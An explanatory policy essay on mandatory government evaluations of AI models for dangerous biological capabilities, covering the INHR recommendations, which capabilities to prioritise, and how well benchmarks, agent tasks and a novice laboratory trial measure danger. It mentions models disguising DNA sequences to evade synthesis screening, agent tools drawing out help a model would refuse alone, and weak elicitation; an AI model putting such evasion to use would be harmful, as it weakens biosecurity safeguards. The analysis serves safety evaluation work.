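# Mandatory safety evaluations for dangerous biological capabilities in AI models, and what should follow when one is found

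## What is being proposed, and what must a reader know first?

A biological safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help somebody cause an epidemic or other large-scale biological harm. The companies that build the most capable models already run such tests, but they largely choose the methods and decide how to respond to the results themselves. In December 2025, an international working group with Chinese and American members asked governments to take over some of that control. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) proposes, in the sixth of its twenty points, that governments require high-priority evaluations to be done regularly and "actively consider appropriate consequences and necessary remedial actions" when testers find a capability of concern. A capability of concern is a model's ability to help cause large-scale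 biological harm. A remedial action is any step taken or required because of such a finding, from stronger filters to withdrawal of the model.

### Who made the recommendation

INHR is a civil-society organisation registered in the United States, with a branch in Geneva. Together with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, it hosts a dialogue on the safety of military AI. Retired generals, diplomats, technical experts and business people from thirteen countries, including Russia and India, take part. In May 2024 the dialogue convened a working group on AI and biotechnology, which met in Thailand, the United States and online. Through 2025 the group consulted experts in Geneva and Shanghai.

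These are Track 2 talks, in which private experts, many of them former officials, discuss what their governments find hard to discuss directly. DefenseScoop's news report *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes one such meeting in Thailand in May 2024. The reporter names neither INHR nor CNAS, but the place, the month and the planned new theme of AI and chemical and biological weapons all match. CNAS (2024) also carries an extract from the report on its site under the name of Jack Shanahan, a retired US general and CNAS fellow who took part. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that earlier rounds had moved from broad principles to detailed standards for testing military AI, and that the participants hoped to do the same for biological and chemical threats. That history may explain why testing is so prominent in the recommendations.

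INHR launched the text on 12 December 2025 at the Palais des Nations in Geneva, during a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The United Nations' event page (2025) confirms the date and the room. INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025) announced speakers from Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the United Services Institution of India. The UN's disarmament office keeps the launch text, dated December 2025, on its meetings site, and INHR directs readers to its own website for the latest version.

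Fourteen organisations endorsed the launch text. An undated and apparently later copy of INHR's *Recommendations* has fifteen:

- From China: the Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy, the Horizon Insights Center, a photosynthesis and environment laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, which also works from Singapore.
- From the United States: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Council on Strategic Risks and Sentinel Bio.
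- From Switzerland, alone or jointly with another country: INHR Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, the development group CECIDE (also Guinea) and Pour Demain (also Belgium).
- From elsewhere: the United Services Institution of India, Alethia XAI (Poland), Ailurus (United Kingdom) and AI Safety Asia (Hong Kong).

Pour Demain and AI Safety Asia are new, and St Petersburg State University, which endorsed the launch text, is no longer listed. CNAS experts helped with the drafting, but CNAS has a policy of not endorsing anything as an institution. Neither list includes a government or any of the large AI developers.

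The signatories want governments to "require" the evaluations but only to "consider" consequences, and they name no specific consequences or enforcer. They want each country to designate an agency for AI and biosecurity, but as a technical point of contact with no stated power to order anything. They are even more cautious in the eleventh recommendation, which is that governments should consider whether mandates would be useful where competition keeps companies from adopting good practice voluntarily. The text probably doesn't specify a regulator because it was meant to suit institutes in China, India and the United States at once.

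Sixteen months earlier, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues had made a more specific proposal in the *Science* article *AI and biosecurity* (2024). They called for legislation that would let a US federal agency evaluate a narrow class of advanced biological models before release and impose safety measures if needed. Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins, one of the co-authors, was also among the speakers announced for the Geneva launch.

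### Two kinds of model, and the physical world

The recommendations cover two kinds of AI. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learns from broad data and can do many kinds of tasks. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as genome or protein sequences, and does tasks in the life sciences. Steph Guerra, a biologist interviewed for RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), describes biological tools that produce DNA and RNA sequences instead of text. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

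General-purpose and biological models raise different worries. Someone with little training might use a general-purpose model as a tutor, to gather scattered information, explain it and help when something goes wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such tailored help can allow more people to cause harm by reducing the expertise they need. A biological model is less useful to a beginner, who would not know what to ask it or what to do with its output. The fear is that a skilled person could use it to design something worse than what exists in nature. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a model that can design a harmless virus to carry a gene therapy might also help design a more dangerous one.

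The line between the two is also blurring, because AI agents, which carry out chains of steps with software tools, can now operate biological models and laboratory equipment on a user's behalf. A person who could never have used a specialised tool may be able to ask for its results in plain English. INHR and its co-signatories therefore want connected systems tested as well as single models.

A would-be attacker who has instructions or a genetic sequence still has to obtain materials and equipment and make the laboratory work succeed by hand, which scientists spend years learning to do. A genetic design also has to be made into physical DNA, and many people order DNA from companies that can check what they are asked to make. Some scientists conclude that safeguards at this step would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues disagreed because no country legally required such checks in 2024, and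 because they doubted that checks would catch every malicious buyer. Their first objection has since weakened, because the United States has imposed new rules on synthetic DNA orders, according to Homeland Security Newswire's November 2026 round-up, *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

How much AI lowers the overall barrier to biological weapons is therefore uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this to the material obstacles and the difficulty of studying the question. Homeland Security Newswire's commentary *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological-weapons project by itself. But laboratory robots and cheaper data on pathogens could remove some of the obstacles, and a law written only for today's models would soon be out of date.

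### The vocabulary of testing

The terms used in this debate need no pathogen to explain them. Take a chatbot that people consult about brewing beer at home.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or help a person do, regardless of what its developer intended. For example, a tester might describe a batch that has stopped fermenting and check whether the model finds the cause. The simplest kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In red-teaming, experts act as someone trying to misuse the model and change their approach as it responds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes controlled studies as the usual way to find out how a model affects people's success at a real task.

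Such studies measure uplift, or how much better a person does with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. Suppose twelve of forty beginners brew successfully with internet access alone, while eighteen of another forty succeed with the internet and the chatbot. The success rate rises from 30 to 45 per cent, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If everyone in the comparison group also had a good brewing manual, the uplift might vanish, even though the model was the same. Measured uplift therefore depends partly on which comparison the researchers choose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists uplift studies among its priorities for biological security, together with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

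The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. A tester who supplies reference books and a calculator, allows ten attempts and keeps the best will usually report a more capable model than one who asks the brewing question once. NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, launched an international working group with Concordia AI partly because, without consistent reporting, readers may mistake a difference between two test set-ups for a difference between two models. A low score can mean a weak model or a half-hearted test, and a developer that would rather not find anything has an obvious temptation to run a half-hearted one.

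Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a deployed model. To keep its advice from children, the brewing company can train the model to refuse them, filter questions and answers, and watch accounts for suspicious use. It can also reserve detailed recipes for customers whose age and purpose it has checked, which is called managed access. Before training, it can leave brewing texts out of the data so that the model never learns the subject properly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classes this as capability limitation.

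A safeguard evaluation tests whether those protections stop forbidden help from reaching a user. Here the tester pretends to be a fifteen-year-old with a borrowed adult account and tries to get a recipe. Capability and safeguard evaluations can give opposite results, since an expert model may be very well guarded and a mediocre one not guarded at all. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for developers, asks for a version close to the public one and another without safety filters or safety training, to learn what the model could do if someone got round the protections. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, begins by acknowledging that there is no agreed way to tell whether the protections work.

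A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a stated response is due. The brewing company might promise to check every customer's age if its model lets half of all beginners produce a drinkable beer. It has to set the number before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to find that the model fell just short. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a safe laboratory counterpart, in which evaluators could test AI-run robots on a benign microbe and set the threshold at some share of the steps done without human help. Developers' own thresholds are less precise. In a survey of published safety frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum found slight variations on a single test, whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The result depends heavily on the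 word "significantly", which the test does not quantify.

The safeguards described so far depend on the developer controlling the model. A developer gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download, copy and alter them, and the developer can't refuse users or withdraw the copies. The developers of Evo, a biological model trained on genomes, tried to reduce the risk by leaving viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of its training data before publishing the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses belonged to a benign family, so nobody was at risk, but the further training undid the precaution. Most biological AI tools are open-weight, according to the *International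 AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Three decisions, not one

Calls for mandatory testing tend to run together three decisions that a government can make separately, and can get right or wrong separately.

The signatories of the INHR text would start by testing for capabilities that could lead to global harm, but that criterion doesn't specify which capabilities those are. They also want testers to avoid creating a danger in order to prove it exists, and to use safe substitute experiments where necessary.

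Another question is what a result should trigger. NTI notes that developers already use findings to decide whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access, increase monitoring or change a launch. But risk depends on the safeguards, the likely users and the physical obstacles as well as on the model's capability, so two evaluators could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to hold a model back. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) calls for clear triggers for action, set in advance, in addition to voluntary safeguards.

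The last question is who can compel a developer to test, or to act on the result. A law can require testing but leave much of the method and the consequence to the company, as the EU AI Act does. Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must assess and mitigate biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that these providers keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report those risks, and recommends tying capability thresholds to named responses.

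No international body can fill the gap. The Biological Weapons Convention has no institution of its own, and its members' working group ended its session without agreeing on a final report (Guthrie 2025). Delegates said a new institution would need a decade or more before it could even host a fund. If anyone compels developers to test their models before then, it will almost certainly be national governments or the European Union.

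## Which biological capabilities should be tested first?

Testers looking for the "global harm" that concerns INHR must first choose which tasks to set a model. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with the few capabilities that could cause an epidemic, and argues that biologists already have a good idea which those are. Most of the group work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), published in *PLOS Computational Biology*, revises the argument.

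### A list borrowed from the laboratory

Dual-use research is scientific work that can do good or harm. US policy uses the term "dual-use research of concern" for life-science work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health on a large scale. Scientists and officials have argued for decades over which experiments deserve that label, considering both laboratory accidents and deliberate misuse.

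Pannu and colleagues want AI testers to use the results of that argument. Biological models aim to speed up work that researchers now do at the bench by trial and error, or to do it entirely on a computer. If an experiment needs oversight in the laboratory, a model that can do much of the same work deserves a test. The 2024 preprint takes seven categories from existing US policy:

- making a pathogen or toxin more harmful
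- defeating immunity or a vaccine without a medical or agricultural reason
- resisting treatment or escaping detection
- making a pathogen or toxin more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it affects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct pathogen or toxin

None of the categories names a particular pathogen. Many biosecurity rules rely on lists of named organisms, which are easy to follow. Pannu and colleagues would keep such lists for controlling who can obtain or export the organisms. But biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, and a design tool might produce something that isn't on any list. Officials who rely on a list may also stop watching for new dangers.

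Pannu and colleagues narrow the seven categories further by asking whether the harm could spread by itself. A toxin can kill many people but harms only those exposed to it, whereas a disease that passes from host to host can overwhelm hospitals and force governments into severe containment measures. They would therefore give priority to capabilities that could help create a transmissible agent able to cause a pandemic, or a comparable disaster among animals or plants. They acknowledge that ordinary laboratory safety pays most attention to small, common accidents, but defend their choice by the size of the possible harm.

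This ranking follows a May 2024 White House policy, which placed work that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential under the strictest oversight, regardless of the starting organism. Presidents can replace such policies, so a testing law should set out its own criteria rather than refer to this one.

A capability therefore makes the short list if it matches a recognised kind of dual-use work, can be measured, and could enable, speed up or simplify the creation of something that spreads. According to the preprint, it is hard to quantify how much speeding up is too much. Its working standard is whether a model meaningfully increases the number of people who could cause a catastrophe, but "meaningfully" is no more precise than the "significantly" in developers' own thresholds.

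### Two outcomes and five capabilities

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page focuses on two outcomes. A model might make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories. It might also substantially help someone create new variants of pathogens, or entirely new biological constructs, that could start pandemics. Both outcomes include epidemics among animals and plants, and the centre describes them as the minimum that governments should address. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) listed nearly the same two outcomes in an earlier submission to a US standards agency, but mentioned only pandemics.

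Bloomfield and colleagues define the danger more loosely in *Science*. They want rules to stop advanced models from substantially helping to create "novel or enhanced pathogens" that could cause major epidemics. Their tests would check whether a model could plausibly make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, or evade the immune system and medical treatment.

Testers need a more specific target than an outcome. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024), addressed to the US AI Safety Institute, lists five capabilities that specialists in AI, computational biology, infectious disease, public health and biosecurity agreed were particularly concerning. It credits the list partly to a *Nature* comment by Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*.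 Four of the capabilities involve designing virus subtypes that evade immunity, traits that let a pathogen spread within or between species, changes that turn animal pathogens into human ones, and changes that make a pathogen selectively harm certain populations. The fifth is using a pathogen's genome to model how the disease spreads.

The list includes modeling the spread of disease, which public health agencies do all the time. A capability's place on the list is a reason to test models for it, but a model that scores high may still be very useful.

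Most of the listed capabilities had also not yet been fully realised when the group last reviewed them. In 2025 Pannu and colleagues judged that only one of their AI examples, on evading immunity, had been fully realised and scientifically validated, while others were under active development.

### The cost of testing everything

In the preprint, Pannu and colleagues called the task of testing models for every possible biological accident or misdeed "infeasibly large" and said that attempting it would sacrifice too much scientific knowledge and epidemic preparedness. In the journal version, they called it only a significant challenge, which is easier to defend, since the largest developers already run many different tests.

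Melissa Hopkins (2025) warns against such breadth in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins centre. She argues that dozens of slow, expensive tests would be hard to maintain and could draw attention to lesser risks. She advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that succeeded the AI Safety Institute, to choose the outcomes that matter most, identify the capabilities that lead to them, and only then develop tests. If CAISI started with existing tests, it would probably end up measuring whatever was easiest to measure.

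Hopkins gives no figures for the cost, and nobody seems to have tested her judgement about distraction. Her claim is nevertheless more persuasive for compulsory tests than for voluntary ones, because a company can quickly drop a useless test, while a legal duty may last for years. The duty may also reach university laboratories, whose model developers often lack biosecurity expertise, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out. The Johns Hopkins centre's solution is a standard set of tests from the government or another outside body, so that developers would not have to invent their own and would all face the same standard.

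### The case for studying the whole chain

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, doubt that a model's capabilities are the right place to start. They describe a series of steps: a person forms a harmful intention, turns it into a biological idea and then into data, makes a living agent from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it. A model might help greatly with one step without making the next any easier. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

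They therefore recommend studying how AI affects each link, including materials, skills and laboratories, and focusing on models built or specially trained for biological work instead of all general-purpose models. They also advise against relying on or mandating tests that lack a sound theory or method, which is a direct objection to legislating now.

Some of the group worked for Cohere and Mistral, two AI developers that a testing law might well cover. In a 2024 preprint, Pannu and colleagues had found no public information about biosecurity testing at either company. But most of the other contributors came from universities and an independent research institute, and the contributors' affiliations don't determine whether the argument is sound.

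The review by Peppin and colleagues is limited by its age. It covered studies of models from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk, not an immediate threat. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites newer studies in which AI made novices far more accurate at biological tasks on a computer but did not significantly improve their success in the laboratory. These findings support what Peppin and colleagues said about physical obstacles more than their doubts about what a chatbot adds to an internet search.

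An analysis of the whole chain can help a government judge which links most need guarding, but it can't tell a developer whether a new model is safe to release. The other links probably change more slowly than the models do, so a government could repeat the analysis every year or so, use it to choose which capabilities to test for, and then test each new model for those alone. This is compatible with the proposal by Pannu and colleagues, who would judge each capability by how likely it is to cause large-scale harm in combination with others.

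### Ranking by access and consequence

The 2026 review also recommends concentrating tests on large-scale harm, but it sorts capabilities differently. It places ten uses of biological AI in tiers according to what they could do, how accessible they are and how serious the consequences could be. Data analysis is in the lowest tier. The highest includes redesigning genetic sequences so that DNA companies' checks miss them, and letting an AI system run laboratory experiments. These rank high because they defeat a safeguard or remove human oversight. For each use, the review also identifies where someone could intervene, such as when DNA is ordered.

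The review presents its tiers as a rough guide for governance, not a validated scoring system. Accessibility is also an awkward criterion for a pre-release test, because the developer and the regulator need the result to decide who should have access. The tiers may be more helpful for choosing a remedy than for choosing a test. But they do correct the emphasis of the Johns Hopkins list. In the 2024 preprint, evading checks on DNA orders appears only as an example under resistance and detection, even though this ability could weaken protection against many pathogens at once.

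### A detergent enzyme

A regulator can rule out some capabilities without testing them. Suppose a biological model can design enzymes that remove stains in cold water. An enzyme cannot reproduce or pass from one person to another, and a better detergent matches none of the seven dual-use categories. The worst likely outcome is an allergic reaction among factory workers.

The 2026 review would class protein design in general as a moderate risk. It would raise the tier if the user could also order DNA, worked inside a trusted institution or had an AI system running the experiments. Any of these would make the same skill easier to misuse, even though the detergent itself would be unchanged.

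Suppose the developer finds that its model can rewrite a detergent enzyme so thoroughly that standard software no longer recognises it, yet the enzyme cleans just as well. If that ability carried over to dangerous proteins, it might help someone get past the checks on DNA orders. It would then fall under the category of escaping detection and be relevant to both of the centre's outcomes. The regulator should add it to the list under a narrow name, such as "evading sequence checks", so that ordinary enzyme designers aren't affected. Testers could measure it safely with the detergent enzyme.

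The entry could be removed if DNA companies adopted checks that recognised what a protein does, and those checks caught the rewritten designs every time. The model would be as capable as before, but the capability would no longer lead to danger. Any removal should be provisional. According to the review, companies' revised checks detect redesigned proteins much better, but further progress in AI will soon require stronger ones.

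### What the short list could miss

Toxins rank low by design, although the policy behind the seven categories covers them. The 2026 review describes how researchers used a drug-discovery model to propose tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. Such molecules can't cause an epidemic, so a test for chemical weapons may suit them better, but a government needs to make sure one of its test programmes covers them.

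Diseases of crops and livestock are easy to overlook. The centre includes them in its two outcomes but doesn't name them in any of its five agreed capabilities. A health ministry drawing up the tests might well think only of human patients.

In their preprint, Pannu and colleagues say that tests should measure the likelihood of large-scale harm, regardless of intent. That includes laboratory accidents that could start an epidemic, but leaves those that would injure a single technician to ordinary laboratory safety rules.

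A more serious gap is that a list of capabilities can miss the risks of combining tools. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that categories developed for laboratory research probably won't capture the new risks of several AI capabilities working together. Bloomfield and colleagues expect regulators may need to evaluate models that run experiments by themselves, even if those models weren't trained on biological data. According to the 2026 review, software that lets a model plan and use other tools can also lead it to give help that it would refuse to give on its own. Testing connected systems, as INHR recommends, would address this gap, but a list of capabilities doesn't ensure that evaluators will do so.

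The omission of mirror life is stranger. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature. Nobody has made one, but scientists think mirror bacteria may be possible within decades and worry that immune systems might fail to recognise them. The seven categories mostly describe changes to an existing pathogen or the return of an old one, so a new kind of organism fits none of them well, though the centre's phrase "entirely novel biological constructs" does cover it.

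### Revising the list without a new law

The outcomes have therefore held up better than the detailed categories, so a legislature could write the outcomes into law and leave an agency to maintain the list of capabilities and tests. Bloomfield and colleagues want regulators to have "sufficient, although not unlimited" flexibility to change which models the rules cover, and they want the set of tests updated frequently. The Johns Hopkins centre favours a central set partly because one body could regularly review it. Pannu and colleagues also want developers and policymakers to revise the thresholds as results come in.

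To limit that flexibility, the law could require the agency to review the list every year, publish a reason for each addition or removal, and consult outside scientists except in an emergency. The agency could publish the categories and keep the test questions secret. Some companies already withhold their test content because it might help an attacker, and Pannu and colleagues propose a secure system for sharing such content among developers and governments.

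The agency would also need a reason to remove tests, or the short list would grow into the long one that Hopkins warns about. Pannu and colleagues expect progress in the listed capabilities to be somewhat correlated, although they say this needs more research. If two scores always rose together, the agency could drop the more expensive test. The outcomes named in the law would limit which tests the agency could add. For example, it could introduce a test for crop disease in a few months, but it would have to go back to the legislature before testing chatbots for bad medical advice.

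## How well do present tests measure real danger?

If a law holds back a model because of a test result, that result has to be good evidence of danger outside the test. Current tests range from written questions that software can grade in minutes to trials in which beginners spend weeks at a laboratory bench. More realistic tests take longer, and there are fewer of them. The most realistic test so far showed much less danger than the quick ones had suggested.

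### Question sets

Written questions with automatic marking are the most common kind of biological test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed the published tests of eight developers in 2025 and found that such questions made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The comparison group, where there is one, is usually a panel of experts who answer the same questions without AI.

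Epoch considered SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the widely used question sets. Its questions are about how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong, often with an image to interpret, and the answers are meant not to be available online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of the experts, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities.

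Other test sets are easier to dismiss as measures of real danger. One resembles a science quiz. Another asks the model to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could read the correct version.

A low score on a good question set is reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't help much with dangerous biological work. A high score is harder to interpret. Developers could use these tests to help rule out danger while models scored below experts, but they can no longer use most of them this way.

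Newer question sets resemble real lab work more closely but still differ from it. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests how well models understand and modify laboratory procedures. Models do comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, and worse when a task needs an expert's sense of the most likely or best approach. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan a common kind of DNA work, using a simulator to check the plans. It allows only one request and one answer, whereas a scientist would ask follow-up questions and revise the plan after a failure. It also doesn't measure whether a model improves results in the lab.

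SecureBio combines several tests into one score, the Bio Capabilities Index. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows scores rising clearly over successive generations of models. But some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards that make them refuse risky biology tasks. The index therefore reflects both a model's capabilities and its refusals. If a law set a threshold using such a score, a developer could get below it by adding refusals, even though anyone who bypassed them could still use the capability. SecureBio tests refusals separately with BioTIER.

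A reader commenting below the article raises a more basic objection, asking how anyone could prove that a higher index makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, rather than just showing that the model is better at structured tests. In the article, SecureBio accepts that biological harm requires physical work, and expects danger to emerge along a spectrum rather than at one clear line. The index is useful for noticing a sudden jump that deserves a closer look, but it has no point above which a model is known to be dangerous.

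### Agent tasks

An agent task requires a finished piece of work rather than an answer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, equipped with software tools, on three such tasks: designing DNA fragments, disguising sequences from the checks on DNA orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. Each model attempted each task ten times, and software scored most of the results against fixed criteria.

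For comparison, biologists who could program and had doctorates or similar experience did the same jobs without AI, with up to five hours for each. They worked for 175 hours in total and averaged 33 per cent on fragment design, 22 per cent on evading checks and 20 per cent on the robot. Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three jobs, but that can only be true of models that attempted them all, since three models refused every request to evade checks. Some models had perfect scores on the other two jobs, which have well-documented methods. Models were weakest at evading checks, which has no published method.

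The researchers then tried the robot code in a laboratory, where a person loaded scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and passed any error messages back to the model. All three experiments produced the expected DNA. The model had done worse in simulation, perhaps because it didn't always check its own work there, so a test on a computer can understate a capability as well as exaggerate it.

ABC-Bench covers three steps of a long process and assumes someone has the robot and the materials. Its expert groups had only nine to thirteen members each. Some of the experts' mistakes were in programming, so the models' lead partly reflects skill at writing code.

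*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) tested whether seven models could choose and run specialised biological software. Many scored around 80 per cent when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic task. In two case studies, the agents managed to operate the tools, but most couldn't do so consistently. This is some evidence that tests without context overstate how useful a model would be in practice.

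### Novices at a computer

Neither kind of test involves the person who might misuse the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had several leading models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one long task in one condition. The study covered eight sets of tasks, and the longest took up to 13 hours.

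The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may not have matched the novices' time, and the written results come from few people answering many questions.

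How much a model appears to help can depend on what the comparison group is given. Everyone who attempted one long virology problem received the key scientific paper, and the group without models scored 58 per cent, slightly more than the 53 per cent of the group with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper removed the models' advantage, though they also report refusals and an error in the task's instructions.

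Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and concluded that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. That goes further than the evidence, because someone who doesn't mention a refusal hasn't necessarily obtained dangerous help. The study was also confined to computers, and they call the effect in a physical laboratory an urgent open question.

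### The laboratory trial

The best answer so far comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Earlier public studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. This study had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, calls it the largest and longest of its kind.

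An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI, then 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to complete five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was benign. Staff gave safety training but no technical help, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

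The main measure, fixed before the trial began, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with internet only (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is almost no evidence of which group did better.

The low numbers were a surprise. They also made the trial far less able to detect an effect than its designers had planned:

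| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At the internet group's success rates, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

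There were signs of a smaller benefit. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

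Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers estimated an 85.5 per cent chance of some benefit. They added this analysis after the trial because the planned one had so little power, so it deserves less weight.

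A real attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the tasks into one continuous project, none of which the trial required. But an attacker could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks and could study at home, which the trial forbade. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, partly funded the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. It had no authority over the design, and the advance registration and blind assessment left little room for a funder to influence the main result.

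### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But the designers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, and it turned out to be easier than they thought.

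Some of the failures had more to do with the models. When people asked for help assembling DNA, the models frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, and novices were ill-equipped to notice. SecureBio and RAND later examined the participants' transcripts in *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?* According to a summary by Homeland Security Newswire, the analysis found that models frequently gave incorrect advice, and it suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

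If bad advice caused many of the failures, the trial's result may not hold as models improve. A more accurate model could stop recommending the wrong materials, so novices using it should do better even though it can't make their hands steadier.

Models have improved a great deal since the trial, most of which used systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. In August 2026, Anthropic said its Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others, the Hindustan Times reported in November. This is a company's description of its own product and doesn't concern novices in a laboratory, but it describes a much more capable model than one that confuses beginners with wrong materials. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026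 models, so the best available evidence comes from systems that developers have since replaced several times.

Even a current trial would not measure the risk of an epidemic directly. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. Their prediction is only a judgement, but it is a useful warning against assuming that fivefold uplift means fivefold danger.

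### Half-hearted tests and models that recognise them

A model can look safe in a test because the people using it did not draw out its full ability. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices using models scored 25 per cent. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped to diagnose a failed experiment. The heaviest users of the models did no better at growing cells.

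More skilled testers won't necessarily solve this. Lee and colleagues gave their agents increasingly detailed biological instructions, and performance didn't reliably improve. They conclude that even an expert may find it hard to predict what information an agent needs. Before accepting a low score, a regulator should therefore ask how much effort went into the test, which tools and how many attempts were allowed, and which version of the model was tested.

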